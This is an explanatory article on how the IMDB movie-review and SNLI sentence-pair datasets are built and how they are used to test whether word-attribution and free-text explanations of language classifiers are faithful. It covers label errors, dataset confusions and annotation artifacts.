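# The IMDB movie reviews and the SNLI sentence pairs as test data for explanations of language classifiers

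## What it means to test an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Most modern ones are neural networks. They turn each word into a list of numbers (an embedding), pass these lists through millions of learned weights, and output a score for each label. This arithmetic is too long for a person to follow, so researchers have built methods that explain single predictions, usually by marking the words that mattered most. They then have to test whether the explanations are right.

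Much of that testing has used two collections of English text. The IMDB dataset, which Maas and colleagues released in 2011, holds 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, each labeled positive or negative. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, holds about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by how the second sentence relates to the first.

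The review task is the simpler one. A classifier gets a review that calls an actor "one of the most exciting martial artists on the big screen" and should output *positive*. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses that line as an example. The line comes from Movie Reviews, a set of about 2,000 reviews. The paper's results tables label this set "IMDB", but IMDB is a different dataset, and the two are commonly confused.

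An SNLI pair from the same study has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The correct label is contradiction. The label would be entailment if the premise made the hypothesis true, and neutral if the premise left it open. Annotators marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" as the reason for the label. The contradiction depends on both phrases together, which is hard to show with methods that give each word its own score.

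### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can want an explanation to be faithful or plausible. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Papers often conflated the two until Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

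Suppose a classifier has learned from a batch of reviews by kung fu fans that the word "martial" goes with praise, and labels the review above positive for that reason alone. Nearly everyone will be satisfied with an explanation that highlights "exciting", even though it is false, while the true explanation, which highlights "martial", will look like a malfunction. A false explanation can do harm, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation shows what the model actually based it on.

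Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't know how the model works. Showing that explanations help users do their jobs is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that look better and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier reached its predictions. Comparing explanations with the correct labels also cannot measure faithfulness, since a faithful method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

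### How explanation methods score words

Most explanations that researchers test on IMDB and SNLI assign each input word an importance score, a number for how much the word contributed to the prediction. The methods for computing these scores differ a good deal.

*Gradient* scores measure how fast the model's output would change if a word's embedding shifted very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all words. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018), which illustrates the method on IMDB test reviews, describes the top-scoring words as those that need the least change to move the class score the most. Because an embedding has many numbers, each word gets many derivatives, which must be combined into one score.

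*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how gradients can mislead. A simple recurrent network, which processes words one after another, correctly rated "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. The gradient scores put the emphasis entirely on the second clause, but the network rated that clause as positive when given it alone. The network must therefore have used "I hate the movie", which the gradient scores did not emphasize.

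*Input times gradient* multiplies each derivative by the input value, so the result depends on what is in the text as well as on what a small change would do. It still uses the slope at a single point, and that slope can be zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives the input no credit for the rise.

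Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, embeddings made of zeros), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

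Other methods remove words and measure how the classifier's output changes. *Occlusion* blanks out one word at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced *LIME*, which makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. The weights of that model are the importance scores.

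*Shapley sampling*, a method from game theory, adds the words of a text one at a time in many random orders and averages how much the output changes when a given word is added. Computing the exact value would require every possible subset of the words, which is impractical for all but the shortest reviews. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the widely used SHAP family of methods on the same idea. Every removal method also has to replace the missing word with something, called the baseline, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still lists the choice of baseline as an open difficulty for SHAP on language models.

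*Attention weights* need no extra computation, because many networks already use them to average internal word representations. The weights sum to one and can be read as importance scores, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such built-in interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it.

A free-text explanation consists of sentences rather than scores, such as "someone who is holding a stick is not empty-handed". A person or a model can write it, and a model can do so before, after, or together with its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a language model produces before reaching an answer, as a further kind of explanation. Unlike a list of word scores, free text can draw on facts outside the input and describe how two phrases relate. But a model trained on human-written explanations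 learns what people find reasonable to write, and nothing in that training requires the text to match what the classifier did.

### A classifier with an answer key

An explanation is easy to check for a classifier that counts words, multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The classifier labels a review positive if the total is above zero. In the review "Great cast, great music, boring plot", for example, it counts "great" twice, so it adds twice that word's weight to the total.

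| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| music | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| cast | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| plot | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| boring | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

The last column gives the correct attributions. Occlusion reproduces them, since removing both occurrences of "great" lowers the total from +0.4 to −2.0, a drop of 2.4. Integrated gradients give the same result starting from an empty review, because the slope is 1.2 along the whole path and is multiplied by the word's count of 2. In Shapley sampling, the two occurrences add 2.4 whichever words are already present. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same attributions on a linear model.

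The plain gradient gives the weight column instead, which ranks "boring" above "great". Both rankings are correct. The gradient measures how much the total would change if the review contained one more of a word, while the last column shows how much each word added to this review's total. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and another that returns 10. The second is the better place for the next dollar, but an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets 105,000 of the resulting 115,000 dollars from the first.

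Even for a linear classifier, a word's correct score depends on the choice of starting point. Lundberg and Lee measure contributions from the average input, so a word's score is its weight times the difference between its count in the review and its average count. If "great" has a weight of 1.2 and appears twice in a review, its score is 2.4 when measured from a count of zero. If reviews in the collection contain the word 0.5 times on average, its score measured from that average is 1.8. The score therefore depends on the other reviews, even when the classifier and the review being explained stay the same.

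Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models for which they already knew which words mattered. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and restricted both so that no prediction could depend on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. A rival procedure that removed influential words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often doesn't change its prediction. This is good evidence for LIME on small models, but it doesn't show how well LIME works on the models people want explained.

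### Why a neural network has no answer key

Researchers who have a network's file can read every weight, but those weights do not correspond to individual words. "Not" and "good" have a joint effect in "not good", and arithmetic does not determine how to divide that effect between the two words.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that two explanation methods can disagree even when everything about the function is known. The function outputs the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one and so limits the output. The Shapley calculation gives each number half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

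Some of this disagreement is systematic. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including gradients, occlusion and LIME, all fit a linear model to the network in a neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and measure the error of the fit. Han et al. also proved that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model overall. This lower bound is zero for the word counter but can be large for a network.

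Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation tells us beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. Common explanations are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. This is true of gradients for differentiable functions in general, and of SHAP for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative when the model's complexity is limited. The proofs cover tabular data, not text, but they suggest that a method's success on a simple model is a poor guide to its value on a complicated one.

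Suppose a method highlights "Tuesday" in a positive review. The method may have failed, or it may have correctly identified a spurious association that the network learned between "Tuesday" and positive reviews. Deleting the word does not show which is true, because the output may change simply because the network was not trained on sentences with missing words. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experiment they could think of distinguished between a faulty method, a faulty network and an artifact of altering the input.

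### Indirect tests

Sun describes the situation in 2026 similarly, saying that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Six kinds of test recur in work on IMDB and SNLI.

- Agreement between methods: researchers compute scores for the same prediction in two ways and check whether the words come out in a similar order.
- Deletion: they remove or mask the words with the highest scores and measure the effect on the model.
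- Comparison with human highlights: they measure how far the top-scoring words overlap with the words that annotators marked as the reason for the label.
- Counterfactual edits: they change a text slightly, so that its correct label or the model's prediction flips, and check whether the explanation picks out the change.
- Planted cues: they add an artificial word or pattern to the training data, so that they know what the model relies on, and see whether the explanation finds it.
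- Tests of written explanations: they alter the input in a way that changes the model's answer, for instance by inserting a word, and check whether the free-text explanation mentions the alteration.

None of these tests can prove that a method is always faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is misguided to try. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so there will always be some input for which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and they suggest that it might be faithful for movie-review sentiment but not for question answering.

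The result of a test therefore depends partly on the choice of test data. When Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on IMDB, all the methods they compared gave equivalent scores. This agreement doesn't show that the methods are reliable, because the network had become close to the word counter above, where these methods cannot disagree. On the same reviews, but with a recurrent network that multiplies internal signals together, one of the methods gave different scores from integrated gradients.

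Whether an explanation method beats random scores can also depend on the dataset. Atanasova and colleagues rated explanation methods on five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human highlights, and averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 1. For one recurrent network, LIME scored 0.76 on SNLI and random scores got 0.17. On Movie Reviews, LIME scored 0.23 and random scores got 0.34. They suspect that text length explains the difference, since the reviews average about 835 words and the SNLI pairs 27. The network was also much worse at classifying reviews than sentence pairs, so length may not be the only cause. A test result on IMDB or SNLI may therefore reflect the data as well as the explanation.

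## How the IMDB review dataset was made and what it contains

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) made the IMDB dataset of movie reviews to test the word embeddings they developed in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. Embeddings learned only from which words occur together put "wonderful" close to "amazing", but they don't capture that both are the opposite of "terrible". Maas and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict star ratings as well.

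The usual test set at the time was 2,000 reviews that Pang and Lee had released in 2004. Maas and colleagues looked up which film each review was about and found that 1,299 of the 2,000 shared a film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 had only positive or only negative ones. Pang and Lee had also published a standard split into training and test sets, in which about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could get many of these right by memorizing that a certain character's name appears in positive reviews. A faithful explanation would then highlight the name and look like a mistake, as with "martial" in the kung fu example.

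### Choosing and labeling the reviews

Maas and colleagues gathered 50,000 reviews from IMDB, with no more than 30 for any film. They split them into a training set and a test set of 25,000 reviews each, with no film in both. Each set therefore covers at least 834 films. Learning the name of a character who appears in only one film doesn't help a classifier on the test set, but learning the names of actors and directors might, since most of them work on more than one film.

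The labels are based on reviewers' IMDB ratings, which range from 1 to 10 stars. Reviews with 4 stars or fewer count as negative, and those with 7 or more count as positive. Maas and colleagues left out reviews with 5 or 6 stars and took equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Stanford's download page, *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the reviews as "highly polar", though that description fits reviews with 4 or 7 stars poorly.

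The README file in the download, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, describes another 50,000 reviews without labels, which do include middling ones. It also explains that each file name contains the review's number and star rating, so "200_8.txt" is review number 200, with 8 stars. The two labels omit these ratings, and a researcher could use them to check whether explanations differ between 1-star and 4-star reviews. Another file gives an expected star rating for every word in the vocabulary. It shows which words go with high ratings in the data, but not which of them a particular classifier uses.

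Later users do not always keep the original halves. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025), which calls IMDB the most common benchmark for sentiment analysis, describes a random split into 15,000 training, 5,000 validation and 25,000 test reviews. If such a split starts from the pooled 50,000, reviews of the same film can appear in both the training and test sets. A milder version of this problem arises when users set aside random training reviews for validation, because Maas and colleagues separated films only between the two halves.

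### How far single words get

Maas and colleagues tested all their methods with a linear classifier, similar to the word counter in the previous section. The simplest version used only which words appear in a review, not their order, and classified 87.80% of the test reviews correctly. A variant that gives more weight to words found mainly in one class got 88.23%. The best result in the paper, 88.89%, came from combining the simple word record with the new embeddings, trained in this case on the unlabeled reviews as well.

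The best method correctly classifies about 270 more of the 25,000 test reviews than the simplest method. This difference is small, but it is more than noise because the test set is so large that the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points.

So a classifier trained on labeled reviews can correctly classify nearly nine in ten reviews from their vocabulary alone. Scores on IMDB give some reason to suspect that neural networks trained on it do the same. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, report an F1 score (a measure that combines two kinds of error) of 0.88 on a smaller IMDB test set for a recurrent network, which reads words in order. The network did about as well as the 2011 classifier, which doesn't use word order. But two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so the similar scores do not establish that the network ignores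 word order.

### Wrong labels

The labels come from the star ratings that the writers gave the films, and nobody checked them against the text, so a label may not match its review. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) give two examples in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. One review calls the film a disappointment full of clichés and concludes that "the form was good, but the content pretty horrible", yet it is labeled positive. Another ends with "Definitely would recommend" and is labeled negative. These writers may have clicked on the wrong star, but there is no way to tell from the dataset.

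Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how common such cases are. They had a simple classifier predict the label of every IMDB test review, using cross-validation so that it never predicted a review it had trained on. They counted how often the classifier favored the opposite label with at least its usual confidence for that label, and used this count to estimate the total number of label errors. They then flagged that many reviews, 1,310, as possibly mislabeled, starting with those where the prediction and label disagreed most.

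Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each suspect label. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By that rule, 725 labels, or 2.9% of the test set, were wrong.

Chong and colleagues found that some workers under this procedure spent implausibly little time on the text and often disagreed with everyone else. They added safeguards and had workers judge the same 1,310 reviews again.

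| Verdict of the five workers | Northcutt and colleagues | Chong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the original label | 585 | 769 |
| Majority for a different label | 173 | 183 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 |
| Total counted as errors | 725 (2.9%) | 541 (2.2%) |

Agreement among the workers rose from 0.13 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the results for a review often differed between the two rounds. Only 105 reviews, or 0.4% of the test set, had a majority for a different label in both rounds.

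The 2.9% figure is therefore easy to misread. Most of the 725 are reviews on which the workers could not agree, and many of those are probably mixed reviews. There may also be errors among the 23,690 reviews that the classifier did not flag, since nobody checked them. Researchers cannot easily filter out the bad labels either. Chong and colleagues trained a stronger classifier and found that real errors stood out less in its results than labels flipped at random, and overlapped more with correctly labeled reviews.

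Mislabeled reviews don't matter much for most tests of explanations, because an explanation is about the classifier's prediction, whatever the label. They can matter when the test uses the label. For example, when Atanasova and colleagues compared explanations with human highlights, they computed importance scores for the label in the dataset, not the predicted one. On a mislabeled review, this means scoring words as evidence for an opinion the writer did not express.

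### A review with four reasons

The redundancy of the text is a bigger difficulty than the labels. Take this invented review:

> Dull story, wooden acting, awful music. Avoid.

Suppose a linear classifier gives "dull", "wooden", "awful" and "avoid" a weight of −2 each and every other word a weight of zero. The total is −8. The classifier converts totals into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, in which the probability of *positive* is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Here is what happens as someone removes the four words, in any order:

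| Negative words removed | Total | Probability of *negative* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 99.97% |
| 1 | −6 | 99.75% |
| 2 | −4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | −2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |

Which word is the reason for the prediction depends on how "reason" is defined. If it means a word whose removal changes the label, no word qualifies, because removing "awful" or any one of the other three words lowers the probability by about a fifth of a percentage point. If it means a word that is enough for the label by itself, all four qualify, because the probability is still 88% when only one of them remains. Under this second definition, one explanation could highlight only "dull" and another only "avoid", and both would be correct.

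A method that divides the credit would give each word a quarter, which is a fair description of this classifier. But another classifier, with a weight of −8 for "awful" and zero for everything else, would give this review exactly the same probability. For that classifier, four equal shares would be wrong, because "awful" is the only word that affects the prediction. A person who sees only the review and the prediction can't tell which classifier was used, and would probably accept either explanation.

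Researchers testing faithfulness also have to specify which sense of "reason" they are measuring. If they remove one word at a time and look at the probabilities, all four words will seem unimportant to the first classifier, even though each removal lowers the total before conversion by 2.

IMDB reviewers repeat their opinions in different words. Jain and Wallace quote a review whose writer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theater or sleep, calls the film "a waste of time", and adds that maybe it is for 5-year-olds. Some reviewers also include their score in the text, such as "4/10", which is enough to reveal the label. A network that gives every word equal attention classifies IMDB reviews almost as well as one that learns its attention weights.

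IMDB has no human highlights, so there is no direct count of the pieces of evidence in a typical review. The Movie Reviews dataset gives a rough idea. For *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked people to mark all the evidence for the label in some of the Movie Reviews texts. In 50 of these, the annotators marked 592 passages, or about 12 per review. The passages averaged 13 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and made up 19% of the text. These reviews are much longer than most of those in IMDB, so 12 is probably too high for IMDB, but reviews with only one decisive phrase still seem to be the exception.

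### Several datasets called "IMDB"

Movie Reviews is the same collection of 2,000 reviews that Maas and colleagues criticized. Zaidan and colleagues later added highlights to most of the reviews, which made the collection attractive for explanation research. Their annotators did not have to highlight every relevant passage. The old highlights cover 7.5% of the text in the 150 validation reviews where DeYoung and colleagues kept them, well under half the share in the 50 reviews with exhaustive highlights. DeYoung and colleagues also collected exhaustive highlights for all 200 test reviews.

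They made sure that no review appears in more than one part of the data. But they kept the old division and did not separate films, so the overlap in films that led to the creation of IMDB is probably still there. A character's name could therefore be a real cue for a classifier trained on Movie Reviews.

Atanasova and colleagues mislabel Movie Reviews as "IMDB" in their text as well as in the headings of their results. They write that a set of tweets they also used is "considerably bigger than IMDB". The set has about 27,500 tweets, which is far more than the 2,000 texts in Movie Reviews but only about half the number of labeled reviews in IMDB.

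Jain and Wallace used only some of the reviews in the real IMDB dataset. They describe the full 50,000, split in half, but their statistics list 25,000 training reviews and only 4,356 test reviews. This smaller version appears again in the dispute over attention weights. Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite a small sample of IMDB reviews to reverse the sentiment of each, and papers sometimes call the resulting dataset "IMDB" too.

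| Dataset | Labeled reviews | Average length | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, full | 25,000 training, 25,000 test | Not stated in the 2011 paper | Labels from stars; star ratings in the file names |
| IMDB in Jain and Wallace | 25,000 training, 4,356 test | 179 tokens | Labels only |
| Movie Reviews in DeYoung and colleagues | 1,600 training, 200 validation, 200 test | 774 tokens | Labels and highlights, exhaustive for the test reviews |
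| Movie Reviews in Atanasova and colleagues | 1,399 training, 199 validation, 199 test | 835 tokens | Labels and highlights, about 56 tokens per review |
| Edited IMDB reviews of Kaushik and colleagues | Small sample of IMDB | Not comparable | Each review paired with a rewritten version that has the opposite label |

Papers sometimes don't say which of these datasets they used, but readers can usually tell from the numbers. A test set of about 200 reviews suggests Movie Reviews, as does any comparison with human highlights, unless the researchers collected their own.

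Scores from different rows are not comparable, most obviously because the reviews differ in length. A test that deletes the top 10% of a text removes about 18 tokens from an average review in the Jain and Wallace version and 77 from one in Movie Reviews, and what remains may contain a very different amount of evidence. Atanasova and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, that accepts at most 512 tokens, fewer than the average review in their data contains. DeYoung and colleagues got around the same limit by processing long reviews in pieces and passing the results to a recurrent network. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.97, against 0.86 for the one in Atanasova and colleagues, so the two teams were explaining classifiers of quite different quality even though both used Movie Reviews.

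The small test set also makes results less certain. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points on 199 reviews, more than ten times as large as on the full IMDB test set of 25,000. A difference between two explanation methods that would be reliable on the full set could easily be due to chance on 199 reviews.

Atanasova et al. and DeYoung et al. both measured how well importance scores rank the highlighted words above the rest, using closely related measures that run from 0 to 1. Random scores got 0.08 in the first study and 0.26 in the second. Most of this gap probably comes from the highlights, because random scores do better when a larger share of the text is highlighted, and DeYoung et al. had exhaustive highlights for their test reviews. The best explanation method in Atanasova et al. got 0.19, more than twice the random baseline in that study, but someone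 who compared the two studies' IMDB results directly would wrongly conclude that it was worse than guessing.

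## How SNLI was made and how its wording gives away labels

For SNLI, paid workers were given a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit the label. They fell into habits of wording for each label, and classifiers can learn those habits. IMDB reviewers, by contrast, wrote for other moviegoers, and their star ratings later determined the labels.

### Two sentences about one photo

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They wanted a dataset large enough to train neural networks, since the main hand-labeled sets of the time had fewer than a thousand pairs each. They also wanted to remove an ambiguity that made many earlier labels arbitrary. For example, a sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both are about the same sinking, but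 the right label is neutral if they could be about different boats.

No general rule settles whether annotators should assume that two sentences describe the same event. If they never assume this, they will find almost no contradictions, except between sweeping universal claims. But always assuming it gives absurd results. "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would contradict a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, because one event cannot be both.

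Bowman and colleagues avoided the problem by using photo captions. Their premises come almost entirely from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowd workers wrote for about 30,000 photos. The hypothesis is another caption for the same photo, so both sentences describe the same scene. If the premise mentions a dog lying in the grass, a worker can safely assume that a dog in the hypothesis is the same dog.

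This assumption makes SNLI stricter than everyday reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes the premise as a complete list of everything important in the scene. One pair has the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five people who labeled it chose contradiction, although both events could easily happen on the same afternoon. The label depends partly on the convention that there is only one photo, and a method that scores words can't attribute that part to any word.

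### Writing and checking the pairs

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. They saw the caption but not the photo, and the instructions told them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world". For each caption they wrote three others: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

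SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Premises average 14.1 tokens and hypotheses 8.3. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part of the data, but each photo has about five captions, so this alone doesn't prevent descriptions of the same photo from appearing in both the training and test sets.

Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of the pairs checked, including all the development and test pairs. Four more workers labeled each checked pair, so each had five labels, counting the writer's own. If at least three of the five labels matched, that label became the *gold label*.

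| Outcome for the checked pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% |
| Gold label matches the writer's label (includes the row above) | 91.2% |
| Gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% |
| No gold label | 2.0% |

Researchers usually leave out the pairs with no gold label. Agreement between annotators was 0.70 overall by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Annotators disagreed, for example, about the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

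More than 500,000 training pairs have only the writer's label. If they are like the pairs that were checked, the writer's label would not be the majority label out of five for about one in eleven of them.

### Words that give away the label

An *annotation artifact* is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people wrote it and gives away the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate it with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For entailment, the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out the people's sexes and makes their number less exact. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a purpose, saying that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker used a negation,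 "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Many other workers used the same three strategies.

To measure how much this gives away, Gururangan and colleagues trained a *hypothesis-only classifier*, which never receives the premise. They used fastText, a simple program that counts words and pairs of neighboring words. It classified 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

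The hypothesis alone gives away the label for roughly half of the pairs rather than two thirds, because the classifier gets some of its 67% right by chance. Suppose the hypothesis fully gives away the label for a share *k* of the pairs, and the classifier guesses at random among the three labels on the rest. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/3 = 0.67, so *k* is about 0.5. This estimate is rough because real clues vary in how strongly they indicate a label.

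Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% with a recurrent network. They also looked for giveaway words by calculating, for each word, what share of the hypotheses containing it have each label. The percentages below are theirs, and the habits are mostly those that Gururangan and colleagues suggest.

| Label | Giveaway words and how often they go with this label | Probable habit |
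|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" 90%, "least" 90% | Replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one, such as "guitar" with "instrument" |
| Neutral | "tall" 93%, "competition" 88%, "because" 83% | Adding a detail, cause or purpose that the caption leaves open |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" 100%, "sleeping" 88%, "cat" 84% | Emptying the scene, putting people to sleep, or turning the dog into a cat |

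Flickr30k captions mostly describe activities, and "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, so a worker in a hurry can use it to write a contradiction quickly. Some of the workers' habits may come from the instructions, where the sample answers use "animals" and "outdoors" for entailment and add a purpose, "to catch a stick", for neutral. These patterns are common in the data.

No single word explains much of the 67%. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they go with each label, and none of the top five for contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier combines many weak clues, including some phrases. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed. They found that 99.7% of hypotheses with "tall human" are neutral and 96.4% of those with "in this picture" are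 entailments. About a third of the training pairs contain at least one pattern that goes with a single label more than 80% of the time. Removing every pair with a pattern that goes with a single label more than 50% of the time left only 4% of the training data.

Length is also a clue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, because added details make a hypothesis longer, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other labels.

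Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The relative gain was largest on SNLI, where the classifier scored twice as high as that guess. But the hypotheses also gave away many labels in one dataset that a program had generated from existing annotations, so the problem doesn't come only from asking people to write hypotheses.

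### Easy and hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair *easy* if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and *hard* if it didn't. They then tested three of the best models of the time, giving them both sentences. The models scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

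The gap may arise because models use the artifacts, but it could have other causes. A model that used no artifacts might still do better on the easy pairs if workers who use stock phrases also write more obvious examples. The hard set probably also has a higher proportion of doubtful labels, because a wrong label is likely to disagree with the clues in the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues print one hard pair with a premise about a bare-chested man and a hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair". Its gold label is entailment. A model that predicts a different label may have relied on "no", which usually goes with contradiction, or it may have correctly distinguished a bare chest from a hairless one.

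Liu and colleagues made a stricter split, with an easy set in which every giveaway pattern in the hypothesis points to the correct label and a hard set in which every one points to a wrong label. InferSent, the recurrent network that Poliak and colleagues had adapted, scored 97.2% on the easy set and 58.9% on the hard set. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 98.9% on the easy set and 75.8% on the hard set.

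Better models have narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs but haven't closed it. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI and several other datasets and got 84.7% on the original hard pairs and 92.6% on the whole test set, which implies about 96% on the easy ones. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis reached 71% to 72%, not much more than the word counter of 2018. So most of the clues to the label in the hypothesis seem to be in its words and short phrases.

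Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment pairs. Deletion would also remove many good examples, such as pairs that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

### Language models as workers, and training around the artifacts

Language models also produce these artifacts, which suggests that bored, underpaid people are not the only cause. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models wrote hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers were between 86% and 96% accurate on the models' sentences, compared with 72%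 on the human ones.

The models' hypotheses were even less varied than the workers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, so some of the same patterns appear in both. Mistral often reused "sitting" and "couch" from the example in the instructions. The task itself therefore seems to encourage these shortcuts, whether people or models do it. Newer models may write more varied sentences, but anyone who uses a model to extend SNLI has good reason to run the check.

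Another approach is to change the training instead of the data. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a hypothesis-only model, then trained a normal model with less weight on pairs about which the hypothesis-only model was more confident. A pair with 95% confidence gets a little over a quarter of the weight of one with 40%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of test pairs on which the two models gave the same answer fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

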